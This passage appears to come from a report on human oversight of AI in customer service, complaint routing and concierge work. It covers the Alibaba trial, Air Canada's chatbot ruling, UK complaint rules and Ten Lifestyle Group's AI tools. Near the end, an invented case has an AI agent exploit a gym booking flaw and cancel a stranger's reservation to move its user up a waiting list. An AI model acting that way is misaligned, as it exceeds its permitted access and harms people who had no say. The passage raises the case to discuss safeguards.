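In August 2024 Alibaba tried the opposite arrangement, again on Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 647 workers. For 302 of them, an AI agent conducted the chats that Alibaba considered standard enough for it to handle, about 6% of the total, while the worker supervised. Monitoring software alerted the worker if the AI couldn't solve the problem or the customer seemed frustrated, and the worker could also step in without an alert. A worker who stepped in finished the chat herself. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the AI.

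The standard chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Customers came back about as often as before, although a finer-grained analysis found that they came back more often. To see where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues matched each AI chat with a similar one that a person had handled alone. The table converts their logarithmic estimates of chat length into percentages.

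| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called the worker because the problem was beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called the worker because the customer was upset | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
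| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

When the AI didn't know how to finish a chat, workers could take over and finish it, though this took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already upset. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, and workers who took over at that point asked fewer questions, offered fewer solutions and sent about nine messages instead of ten. They showed as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these chats were beyond saving and put in less effort. Pay may have contributed. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for their ordinary chats by a quality bonus, but it seems to have paid for the standard ones by volume alone. That gave workers little reason to try harder, though it can't explain why they made the least effort with upset customers.

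The 0.93-point figure probably overstates the harm of a late handover. The researchers matched chats on the customer, the worker and the type of problem, but could not match them on how upset the customer would have become. The software picked out furious customers, some of whom would have been furious with a human agent too. The workers who stepped in unprompted chose their own cases, so their better results only suggest that acting early helps. The overall fall of 0.41 points is more reliable because it comes from the random assignment.

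Late handovers also account for less of that fall in ratings than their individual scores suggest. When each row's change in rating is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the loss comes from chats in which nobody stepped in. Those customers came back no more often than others, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would have, but they still disliked it. Detecting frustration better would not prevent most of that loss. A 2026 model would presumably write better replies and need a person to step in far less often than in 65% of chats, but a customer who reaches a person after ten useless messages will be just as annoyed.

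Supervising the AI also improved the workers' service in the chats they still handled themselves. They switched away from these chats less often, and their ratings on them rose by 0.09 points. Because these were 94% of all chats, the small gain more than offset the large loss on the standard ones, though the overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. If the gain and loss per chat stayed the same, the average rating would start to fall once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats, far below Klarna's two-thirds. That assumption is pessimistic, since the AI has improved and workers with fewer chats could give each one more attention. Even so, a firm can't assume that a trial on 6% of its chats will predict the results for two-thirds.

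Wang and colleagues also consider having specialists only supervise. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would deal mainly with customers the AI had already failed to help, and they might gradually forget how to do ordinary work. Alibaba would also lose the improvement in its other chats.

### What the people cost

Software projects in banks' call centres could cut costs by 30 to 45%, according to McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank*. McKinsey's later article, *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), explains why these savings may be hard to reach. When an AI agent does customer service in a bank, human oversight often makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost (the cost that grows with the number of cases), and the AI model accounts for 20 to 25%. McKinsey attributes these shares to "our experience so far" and describes no sample, so they are a rule of thumb. They exclude fixed costs such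 as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

If the rule of thumb is roughly right, cheaper AI won't save much. Suppose a case costs $1, with 75 cents for oversight and 25 cents for the model. If the model becomes ten times cheaper, the case still costs 77.5 cents. Reviewing half as many cases lowers the cost to 62.5 cents with the same AI. A manager with a savings target will therefore look for savings in human review first, and McKinsey advises firms to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify reviews that need costly human intervention. As with the 10,000 refunds, whether cutting review is safe depends on how many errors are in the cases people no longer see.

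McKinsey's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long each review takes. In its example of a conversational agent that signs up new bank customers, handling an extra 2,500 customers a year costs about $5,000, or $2 each. If 70 to 75% of that pays for oversight, and specialists review 10 to 20% of cases, as McKinsey expects for this work, each review costs between $7 and $15. At $80 an hour, that pays for 5 to 11 minutes. The estimate combines figures from different examples, but it suggests that McKinsey expects specialists to really check the cases they review, while a bank that budgets for 30 seconds per review will get something closer to the sign-offs at Cigna.

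## Complaints: deciding which ones a person must handle

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and passengers could apply for one after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did offer these fares, but it did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, most of it to make up for the higher fares Moffatt had paid.

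Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, which the chatbot's answer had linked to. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A firm that lets AI answer customers without review therefore can't rely on them to check the answers.

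The ruling does not bind English courts, but they would probably reason similarly, according to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026). How much oversight of a chatbot counts as reasonable is still unsettled. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so a company that produces its terms might do better.

Moffatt's case needed to go to a person, but that alone would not have been enough. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the death, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed late applications. The employee apparently did not have the chat history. If she had seen it, she could have corrected the mistake before Moffatt bought the return ticket five days later. In February 2023 another employee received a screenshot of the chat and admitted that it contained "misleading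 words", but the airline still did not refund the difference, because this employee either lacked the authority to pay or chose not to.

### From a message to the right person

Suppose a bank receives this message through its app: "That's three letters now to my late husband about the overdraft. I rang on Tuesday and your colleague said it was sorted. I can't keep doing this." Routing it takes five steps:

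1. The software recognises a complaint, although the customer never uses the word.
2. It looks for signs of a sensitive matter, such as bereavement, fraud, financial hardship, discrimination, a legal threat or a risk of self-harm. This message mentions a death and a debt. The last sentence is probably exasperation, but it could mean something worse.
3. It summarises the message and the customer's earlier contacts with the bank.
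4. It assigns an urgency. A possible risk of self-harm needs a person within minutes, and so does a fraud in progress.
5. It passes the case to somebody trained to handle it, along with the original message, the three letters and the record of Tuesday's call.

The first step matters because UK firms must treat an expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint, justified or not, if the customer alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. If the software files such a message as a request to update an account, the later steps may never happen.

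The summary "Widow reports overdraft letters after husband's death" would be accurate, but it leaves out the sentence that may matter most. As with an adviser's meeting notes, a reviewer couldn't tell from the summary alone that anything was missing. Here, the reviewer can avoid the problem by reading the three original sentences, which takes a few seconds.

The bank also has to choose one person to deal with both the death and the debt. If the bereavement team gets the case first and then transfers it to the overdraft team, the widow has to explain everything again.

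Once the case reaches the right person, the AI can draft a reply for her to approve. She needs to check its claims as well as its tone. If the draft promises that the letters have stopped, she has to know that somebody has stopped them, since an employee already made that promise on Tuesday. The bank could build this check into the approval step by holding the reply until the system that prints the letters shows the change.

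### What sets off the handover

A firm can use at least four kinds of trigger to decide that a person must handle a message, and the widow's message would test all of them.

| Trigger | How it works | The widow's message | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Looks for words such as "died", "fraud" or "solicitor" | Missed, unless the list includes "late husband" | "Late" on its own would flag every late payment |
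| Sentiment | Scores how upset the wording is | Probably flagged | Misses calm people and flags angry ones with trivial problems |
| Model classification | A model reads the whole message and assigns categories | Flagged for the death and the debt, perhaps not for the last sentence | Mistakes are hard to predict and may change when the model does |
| The customer's request | Transfers anybody who asks for a person | Missed, because she didn't ask | Depends on customers knowing that they need help |

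Keyword systems are the easiest to inspect but the most rigid. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned that some systems might recognise a dispute only if the customer used specific words or syntax.

Sentiment analysis would miss a calm question such as "How do I take my husband off our joint account?", even though the customer may be widowed, getting divorced or escaping from a violent man. In the last case, a routine notice to both account holders could put her in danger. A model that reads for meaning might recognise these possibilities, but only a conversation would show which one is true, and she may not want to have it with a chatbot.

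Letting customers ask for a person, as Klarna now does, catches some cases that the software misses, because customers know things about their lives that they don't put in their messages. But somebody in distress may give up before asking. The triggers work best together, with any one enough to bring in a person.

Customers' use of AI makes these signals less reliable. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, estimates from a small early sample that AI may have contributed to up to 35% of the responses it receives to its initial assessments. It says AI can help people who struggle to express themselves in writing, but some submissions cite laws that don't exist. Professional representatives have sent it about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

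If the widow asked an AI to improve her message, it might become two pages about regulatory breaches and possible legal action, without her last sentence. A router could then send it to the legal team instead of the bereavement team. Another customer's complaint about a £12 fee might contain the same legal threats. According to National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*, firms must handle such complaints like any others. Firms will also be tempted to have AI summarise them, but a reviewer can't read a 200-page submission in a few seconds to check the summary.

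Published research on classifiers offers limited help. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested systems that sorted requests to a digital assistant into 150 categories. The systems did well on requests that fit a category but did poorly at recognising requests that fit none. Today's models are far better, but a complaint router has a similar problem with the most unusual complaints, because it has few examples of them.

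### Where to set the threshold

In an invented example, a bank receives 20,000 messages in a month, of which 200 (1%) are sensitive. A classifier finds 90% of the sensitive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore finds 180, misses 20, and sends staff 990 messages that didn't need a person.

The classifier classifies 95% of all messages correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% and miss every sensitive case. A bank can therefore learn almost nothing useful from a supplier that advertises only an accuracy rate.

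Most classifiers produce a score, and the bank decides how high the score must be before a message goes to a person. The table adds a stricter and a looser setting, and assumes that staff take 3 minutes to assess each flagged message.

| Setting | Sensitive messages found | Missed | Others sent to staff | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: finds 75%, wrongly flags 1% | 150 | 50 | 198 | 17 |
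| Middle: finds 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 180 | 20 | 990 | 59 |
| Loose: finds 97%, wrongly flags 15% | 194 | 6 | 2,970 | 158 |

The middle setting finds 30 more sensitive messages than the strict one and takes 41 more hours of work. At $40 an hour, each extra message costs about $55 to find. The loose setting finds only 14 more than the middle one, at about $285 each. That is still worth paying when the sender is about to transfer her savings to a fraudster, but it is probably too much for a vague threat to call a lawyer. A bank should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of case.

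The loose setting could even help fewer customers than the middle one. About one flagged message in 6 or 7 is sensitive at the middle setting, compared with one in 16 at the loose setting. If staff respond properly to 80% of the sensitive messages flagged at the middle setting, they help 144 customers. If false alarms at the loose setting make them less attentive and they respond properly to only 70%, they help 136.

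A false alarm does less harm here than in many of the earlier examples, because the customer is merely sent to a person she didn't need. But 990 false alarms in the same queue can delay the 180 real cases, so the most urgent messages have to be answered first.

The definition of "sensitive" matters as much as the threshold. Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, found that around half of UK adults show at least one characteristic of vulnerability. If the bank sent every message from these customers to staff, they might have to handle 10,000 of the 20,000. The bank has to consider what customers are asking for as well as who they are. A man with poor eyesight may need larger type to check his balance, but he may need a person to help him dispute a £4,000 transfer.

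It is hard to measure how many cases the classifier misses. At the middle setting, it misses 20 of the 18,830 messages that nobody looks at, or about one in 940. If the bank checked 500 of those messages at random, it would more likely than not find none of the missed cases. It would learn more by checking messages that scored just below the threshold and by tracing every case discovered late back to the customer's first message. Staff who handle bereavements and fraud could also write realistic test messages and mix them with the real ones.

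### What UK firms owe a complainant

The FCA's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require a firm to investigate a complaint "competently, diligently and impartially", obtain more information if necessary, assess fairly whether to uphold it, and explain the decision clearly. The rules don't mention AI or require a person to decide. But an AI can't investigate much if it can only look up the records the customer is disputing. If the bank's system still lists the widow's husband as alive, checking it will only confirm the mistake.

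The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require firms to let customers complain for free. The FCA also expects firms to give almost all complainants a substantive answer within eight weeks. A customer who disagrees with the firm's final response can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. She normally has six months to do so, as the wealth manager Rathbones tells its clients. The firm must comply promptly with any award the ombudsman makes.

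Bad routing can make this right harder to use. If the bank never recognises the widow's message as a complaint, it won't send her a final response, which is the letter that would tell her about the ombudsman. She could still take her case there after eight weeks, but she would have to find that out for herself.

Access to the ombudsman is also changing. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet August 2026* (2026), new rules from October 2026 let it dismiss complaints that other bodies may be better placed to resolve, and a new registration stage will follow in 2027. A bill that the government introduced in May 2026 would require the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, as the FCA intended them. The bill would also set a ten-year limit for most complaints. Both changes would make the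 firm's own handling of a complaint more important, since customers would have less chance of getting a different answer from the ombudsman.

The FCA groups the causes of vulnerability into health, life events, low resilience and limited capability. Its *PS25/19* (2025) requires firms to record two new figures from January 2027: the number of complaints from customers they have identified as vulnerable, and the number about a failure to consider or respond to a customer's vulnerability.

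A bank that is bad at identifying vulnerable customers could look better on the first figure. Suppose two banks each receive 200 complaints from vulnerable customers. If one identifies 180 of them and the other only 100, the second reports fewer and appears to have fewer vulnerable customers in difficulty. The FCA would have to compare the figures with an independent estimate of how many vulnerable customers each bank has.

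The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, is a collection of good and bad practice. It proposes no new rules and holds firms that use AI responsible for what their customers experience, which is close to the tribunal's answer to Air Canada. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards. In its findings on payments firms, the FCA also criticised relying too heavily on staff judgement. The two warnings are consistent, because a firm that has tested neither doesn't know whether its software or its staff misses more vulnerable customers.

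### The American report, three years on

The CFPB's 2023 report is now mostly of historical interest. It was research and created no legal duties, though the CFPB used it to remind firms that existing consumer law applied to their chatbots. The CFPB has since archived the press release with a notice that the information may be outdated. The report is not listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, which covers dozens of documents, most of them cancelled in May 2025. Its absence is only weak evidence that the CFPB still supports it, because a research report contains no guidance to withdraw.

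Much of its criticism concerned chatbots that matched keywords or offered fixed menus, and a 2026 language model would understand most of the customers quoted. But some of their problems had little to do with understanding. One person received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the company's chatbot kept sending them to a login page even though they had no account. The bureau called such dead ends "doom loops". Another customer was told twice that a dispute would be open within 48 hours, but it never appeared. A better model would not have helped either of them unless it could open a dispute or reach somebody who could.

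### AI at the ombudsman and at the firms

All staff at the Financial Ombudsman Service can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for everyday work but not to decide cases, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Separately, in September 2025 the ombudsman introduced three "decision frameworks", which guide caseworkers through questions on subjects such as investment scams. Staff say the frameworks make them faster and more confident. The ombudsman also trains staff to identify vulnerable customers early and prioritise their cases where appropriate.

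Its results for the year were mixed:

- It resolved 46% of complaints within three months, up from 42%.
- Its score for the quality of case handling stayed at 94%.
- The share of cases that led to a complaint about the ombudsman's own service rose from 1.5% to 1.9%.
- Among people who came to it directly, 59% had confidence in the service, up from 58%.

The report gives the share of cases resolved within six months as 77% for the latest year, but as both 72% and 83% for the year before, so it is unclear whether the service improved or got worse. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because in the same year new cases fell by 30% and the ombudsman reorganised its teams and changed its performance targets.

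The FCA's examples are more closely related to routing. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need human advisers. Such a list would be more useful than a fixed set of keywords if staff could add new signs as soon as they noticed them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports a second example, in which a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Clearer wording helps people understand a decision, but a clearly explained refusal can still be wrong.

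No bank, insurer or ombudsman appears to have published how many sensitive complaints its software finds and misses, or whether customers benefit when the software refers them to staff. The ombudsman reported in February 2026 that it received very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This may be because AI causes few problems, or because customers don't know when a firm has used it. The ombudsman asked the FCA for guidance requiring firms to show that automated sorting actively identifies and supports vulnerable customers, which would provide much of the missing evidence.

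The closest experimental evidence is the Alibaba trial, where upset customers gave low ratings even after software had called in a worker. But their chats were about online shopping, so the results for angry shoppers are weak evidence about how to handle a complaint from a quiet widow.

### Refusals and apologies from AI

Customers do not always prefer to hear bad news from a person. In *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) found that people responded better to a disappointing offer from an AI than from a person, because they were less likely to suspect the AI of selfish motives. When the offer was better than expected, they responded better to a person. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people reacted less positively to a favourable decision if an algorithm had made it, but the difference was smaller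 for unfavourable decisions.

If a firm lets AI deliver its refusals for this reason, customers who suspect no selfish motive may also be less likely to challenge a refusal that is wrong. As the insurance cases showed, very few people appeal even when a doctor has signed the letter. A customer who accepts a wrong refusal would still count as a success in satisfaction scores, so the firm also has to check whether the refusals were right.

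Apologies are harder to delegate. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared AI and human replies to participants who had described their own situations. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The study did not involve complaints about money, so it can't show how the widow would react to a letter from her bank.

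If the effect carries over, the most effective apology would be one that an AI wrote and an employee signed, as long as the customer never found out. It would be uncomfortable to run a bereavement service this way. It becomes more defensible if the employee has read the message, corrected the draft and stopped the letters, because she is then signing for work she did herself. At 40 apologies an hour, she has 90 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the file, let alone find out why the bank sent a third letter after promising to stop.

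## Concierge services: dividing the work between AI and staff

Concierge firms sell human help as part of the product, whereas complaints teams have to find the few customers who need it. Concierge firms therefore have to decide how much of the work they can give to software before customers notice or something goes wrong.

Ten Lifestyle Group, a London-listed company, is a useful case because it publishes audited accounts. Banks and other premium brands pay it to book travel, restaurants and tickets for their wealthier customers, whom it calls members. Its staff, known as lifestyle managers, work from more than 20 locations and answer by phone, email and chat. The company changed its name to Ten Technologies Group in September 2026. According to Ten Technologies Group's *Investors*, the new name reflects the growing role of technology in its business.

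### Who gets a lifestyle manager

Ten Lifestyle Group's *Annual Report and Accounts* for the year to August 2025 describes four tools that matter here:

- Ten MAID is the internal system that holds members' details and manages their requests.
- CoPilot, an assistant for lifestyle managers, helps them with the most common kinds of request.
- Ten Guardian, which the company announced as its "AI Guardian", reviews messages to members for tone, accuracy and fit with the brand.
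- Talia talks to members directly. It finds and books restaurants over WhatsApp and similar apps, and passes complicated requests to a lifestyle manager.

Guardian reverses the arrangement in most of the earlier cases by having software check what people write. Fatigue doesn't affect its checks, but it can only compare a message with information it has. CoPilot has a weekly usage rate of 95% and performs 21,000 actions a month. That is about one action a month for every 18 of the 375,000 active members, so staff may use it widely but only for a small part of their work.

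Lifestyle managers still handle complex travel, unusual requests and much of the service for the richest members. How much human help a member gets depends on both her request and the service her bank has bought. Ten Lifestyle Group's *Interim results for the six months ended 28 February 2026* (2026) describes two new contracts. One covers a fully digital service for around a million premium banking customers in Europe. Under the other, lifestyle managers will do most of the work for very wealthy customers of a financial firm in the company's Asia, Middle East and Africa region.

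The digital contract is in a band worth £250,000 to £2 million a year, or 25p to £2 per eligible customer. At £25 an hour, even £2 pays for less than five minutes of staff time. If only one customer in ten uses the service, the budget rises to between £2.50 and £20 per user, but it also has to cover the software. This is probably the service that opened to more than a million customers through the bank's app in September 2026, as described in Ten Technologies Group's *Ten Launches HSBC UK Premier Digital Platform*. When the bank signed the contract, it made the main decision about how to divide these customers' requests between software and staff.

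From 2015 to January 2018, Facebook tested M, a free assistant in Messenger that could book travel or buy a gift. Software suggested responses, and contractors checked them and did whatever the software couldn't. Facebook could afford this for a small group of users in California, but hardly for the more than a billion people on Messenger, and it closed the service. Today's models would need far less help with the errands, but someone still has to pay for staff to handle the cases where a person is worth having.

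### A table in Lisbon and a non-refundable room

In an invented case, a private-bank customer sends her concierge this message: "We land in Lisbon at 00:20 on Saturday 13 March. Two nights somewhere quiet please, and dinner on Saturday. It's Tom's birthday and his first year without a drink. Don't tell him about the dinner!"

An AI assistant finds a couple a hotel at €450 a night and a restaurant with a free table. It copies the arrival date from the message and proposes a room for two nights from Saturday. But they land at 00:20 on Saturday, so they need the room from Friday night. If the hotel keeps to its usual 3 p.m. check-in, they will have to wait almost 15 hours for a bed or pay for another night. They will also have paid €450 for Sunday night, when they planned to be at home.

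Mistakes in a request like this become costly at different points.

| Detail | Possible mistake | When it becomes costly | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The room starts on Saturday instead of Friday | When the customer pays a non-refundable rate | The flight time |
| Names | The booking doesn't match the guest's passport | At check-in, or earlier if a change costs money | The passport details |
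| Cancellation terms | The customer thinks she can get her money back | When her plans change | The hotel's terms for that exact rate |
| Payment | The hotel charges the wrong card or charges twice | When the money leaves, though she can often recover it | The card statement |
| Private details | The hotel learns why Tom doesn't drink, or Tom sees the dinner confirmation | As soon as somebody reads the message | Only what the customer wanted kept private |

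Approval for a booking has to cover the nights, the guests' names and the cancellation terms, as well as the exact amount and account. A lock on amount and account alone, like the one on the $240 refund, would not stop the Lisbon mistake, because the right customer pays the right hotel exactly €900.

Even then, the customer might approve the wrong dates. "Two nights from Saturday 13 March" looks right to her because she wrote "Saturday 13 March" herself. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the screen showed that check-in opened 14 hours and 40 minutes after she landed. A lifestyle manager who has seen this mistake before might notice it without being shown the gap.

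The customer and the lifestyle manager are good at checking different things. The customer knows when she is travelling and what Tom likes, while the manager knows which rates are refundable and which hotels will let guests in early. But the customer uses a concierge so that she doesn't have to check everything herself, and each question makes the service her bank pays for a little less useful. If a firm asks her to approve the flowers, the taxi and the table separately, it gives most of the work back to her.

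A better arrangement would let the AI make bookings that she can cancel for free and ask for her approval once, just before the non-refundable payment. The AI should reserve the table first. If dinner is the reason for the trip and there is a 20% chance that the restaurant is full, paying for the hotel first needlessly risks €900.

Whether a lifestyle manager should also check a booking depends on the likely loss from a mistake. Suppose the AI gets the dates wrong in 2% of hotel bookings and each mistake costs €450, or €9 per booking on average. A manager who catches 80% of these mistakes saves €7.20 per booking. If the check takes five minutes at €30 an hour, it costs €2.50, so it is worth doing. Checking a restaurant table that the customer can cancel for free would save much less, provided somebody notices the mistake before the night of the dinner.

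Paying for flexibility also offers protection. A refundable room that costs €1,000 instead of €900 is worth the extra €100 only if the chance of cancelling is more than one in ten. The extra €100 is a lot to pay for protection against a 2% error rate, but it may be sensible for a couple whose babysitter is unreliable.

### Messages that are accurate but indiscreet

Suppose the AI writes to the restaurant: "Our guests are celebrating a birthday and his first year sober. Please make it special!" The message could pass a check for tone, accuracy and fit with the brand, but it tells strangers about Tom's sobriety, which he may not have mentioned even to his parents. The restaurant needs to know only that it is his birthday and that nobody should offer him wine or a dessert soaked in rum.

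A reviewer can catch a wrong payment by checking the figures against the records, but that check won't catch a message that accurately shares too much of what the records contain. To catch that mistake, she has to know who will read the message, what they need to know and what the customer would mind them knowing. A summary such as "Told the restaurant about the guests' preferences" would hide the mistake, so she needs to see the full text and the recipient.

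The system could store each private fact with a rule about who may know it. For example, restaurants may know that Tom doesn't drink, but nobody outside the firm may know why. Some breaches of discretion would then be as easy to check for as a wrong amount. The rules won't cover everything, because customers rarely spell out what they want kept quiet. This customer said not to tell Tom about the dinner, but she didn't mention that he can see notifications on their shared tablet.

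Recommendations that depend on taste are harder still to judge. A refund has a correct amount, but two excellent concierges could recommend different restaurants to the same couple. The firm learns whether the choice was good only after the meal, and only if the customer is honest. Many people will say they enjoyed a dull evening, particularly to somebody who went to some trouble for them.

This also makes the catch rate difficult to measure. A firm can plant a booking with the wrong date and see whether staff notice. It can also plant an obviously unsuitable restaurant, such as a wine bar for Tom, but most bad recommendations are only slightly worse than the best one. Suppose customers are happy with 90% of the restaurants that people choose and 87% of those that AI chooses. The firm would need honest ratings of about 1,800 meals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

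Lifestyle managers have an advantage if they know the customer. But in a business with staff in more than 20 locations, the manager who picks up the request may never have spoken to her, and he then depends on the notes in MAID, much as the AI does. Ten Lifestyle Group describes AI that tailors dining suggestions to members' preferences and past behaviour, but past behaviour could be misleading here. If the couple mostly booked wine bars two years ago, the AI and the manager would both start with the wrong idea. The manager might call her and ask, which is perhaps the best use of a person at this point.

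Hotels, airlines and event promoters sometimes pay the company commission. This supplier revenue rose by 18% to £4.5 million in the six months to February 2026, about 13% of net revenue. Nothing in the results suggests that commission influences which hotel a member is offered. But a reviewer couldn't detect that influence from one recommendation, because a hotel that pays commission may also be the best choice. Someone would have to check, across many recommendations, how often the top suggestion earned a commission and whether members liked those hotels less.

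### What moved the company's margins

The company's own figures show a growing and somewhat more efficient business. They do not isolate the effect of AI.

| | Year to August 2024 | Year to August 2025 | Six months to February 2025 | Six months to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active members | 349,000 | 375,000 | 354,000 | 436,000 |
| Net revenue | £62.9m | £65.7m | £31.8m | £33.7m |
| Adjusted profit margin | 20.3% | 22.2% | 18.9% | 20.7% |
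| Profit before tax | £0.5m | £2.9m | £1.1m | £0.2m |

The table ends before the full-year results the company published in November 2026. The auditor's opinion in Ten Lifestyle Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) covers that year's financial statements, but the half-year figures are unaudited. An active member is anyone eligible who has used the platform in the past 12 months, so the count measures how many people use the service but not how well it serves them.

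The adjusted margin leaves out depreciation, amortisation, share-based pay and exceptional costs such as restructuring. It also leaves out £3.4 million of the £6.3 million the company spent on technology in the six months to February 2026, because the company accounts for that part as an investment. Subtracting the £3.4 million from adjusted profit would reduce the margin from 20.7% to about 11%. On the same basis, the margin was about 9% a year earlier, so it still improved.

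Exchange rates raised Ten Lifestyle Group's 2025 margin. Its *Preliminary results for the year ended 31 August 2025* (2025) reports a record margin of 22.2%, but at the previous year's exchange rates, adjusted profit would have been £13.2 million on net revenue of £67.1 million, a margin of 19.7%, which is lower than in 2024. In the following half-year, exchange rates lowered the margin to 20.7%. Without currency movements, it would have been about 22.3%. The underlying improvement therefore came mostly in the half-year when the company began to roll out Talia and expanded CoPilot. That timing is consistent with AI having helped, but the company was also restructuring.

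Two efficiency figures for the same half-year look more directly relevant. Net revenue per full-time employee rose 11%, and operating expenses per request fell 9%. Since revenue rose only 6%, or 9% at constant exchange rates, the first figure implies that the company had about 2 to 5% fewer staff. AI may have let the company manage with fewer people, or the company may have cut jobs it could have cut without AI.

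The fall in cost per request has the same weakness as Klarna's averages. Total operating expenses rose by about 3%, so the company must have handled roughly 14% more requests. If many of the extra requests were simple digital bookings, the average cost would fall even if lifestyle managers worked as before. Suppose a request costs £20 when a person handles it and £2 when software does. If the share that people handle drops from 80% to 72%, the average cost falls by 9%, which is a real saving but not evidence that AI made anyone faster.

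The evidence on customer satisfaction is the least certain. In the company's survey, the share of members who called the concierge service a strong or decisive factor in staying with their bank or brand rose from 54% in 2025 to 62% in the six months to February 2026. This measures loyalty rather than satisfaction, and it leaves out customers who closed their accounts after bad service, whose answers could have lowered the score.

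The company also describes a European bank whose programme it moved to digital channels, keeping staff for complex travel and special requests. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of active members rose by 40%. The bank's net promoter score (the share of customers who would warmly recommend a service minus the share who are critical of it) rose by more than 25 points. The result is encouraging, but the company chose the example and had no comparison group. The new members may also have had easier requests and been satisfied with either kind of service.

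These documents are partly marketing, since their readers include investors and banks that might become clients. They include a description of the dining service as "world-leading" and a promise of results "better than the internet / LLM". None of the figures above measures wrong bookings or indiscreet messages, or compares members who dealt with AI to similar members who dealt with a person.

The nearest comparison is the Alibaba trial, in which shoppers gave AI chats lower ratings even when the AI seemed to have solved their problems. Wealthy people booking an anniversary dinner might object more strongly, because they expect attention as part of the service. Or they might be delighted to get a table in 20 seconds without talking to anybody. A concierge company could find out by randomly assigning similar restaurant requests to AI or to lifestyle managers and recording wrong bookings, complaints,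 ratings and whether each customer used the service again.

### When the customer approves and a stranger pays

In the Lisbon case, the customer bears most of the risk of what she approves, but an errand can also harm someone who was never asked to approve it.

In another invented case, a man is fourth on the waiting list for a full Saturday gym class, and he tells his AI agent to improve his place. A flaw in the gym's booking system lets any member's account cancel any reservation. The agent cancels a stranger's reservation, the first person on the waiting list gets her spot, and the man moves up to third. When he finds out, he tells the agent to restore her reservation, but it can't because the class is full again.

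The member approved the goal but probably not the method. If the agent had first asked him for permission to cancel another member's booking, a decent person would have said no, but an approval step shouldn't depend on the approver's decency. Saying yes would benefit him and harm the other member, who would have no part in the decision. A mandate that capped the agent's spending wouldn't protect her either, because the cancellation cost nothing.

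The insurer that refuses a claim also gains at somebody else's expense, but it has a contract with the patient, and she can appeal. The stranger has no agreement with the man or his agent, so her protection has to come mainly from the gym, whose system should let each account cancel only its own bookings. The gym could also hold a cancelled spot for 15 minutes and message its owner so she could reclaim it before anyone else got it. The agent's developer can limit it to joining or leaving the list and managing the man's own reservations.

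Concierge services have always taken places that other people would have liked. Ten offers its members priority concert tickets and restaurant reservations that are not available to the public. The promoters and restaurants have agreed to this, but it leaves fewer places for everybody else. When a lifestyle manager rings a restaurant to plead for a table, the person who answers acts as an approval step for the other diners, because they can check the bookings and refuse to move another guest. An AI agent that deals directly with booking software may never reach such a person.

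Agents can also harm other diners without breaking any rules. Suppose 100 customers each have an agent reserve four tables for Saturday night so that they can choose later. They will use 100 tables and release 300. If the restaurants fill 80% of those at short notice, 60 tables stay empty even though the restaurants had been turning people away. Each customer approved all four of their reservations and could cancel for free. The obvious response for the restaurants is to demand a deposit, and then a booking for the wrong date would cost money as soon as the agent made it.

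## Payments by a customer's own AI agent: banks ask for a human yes

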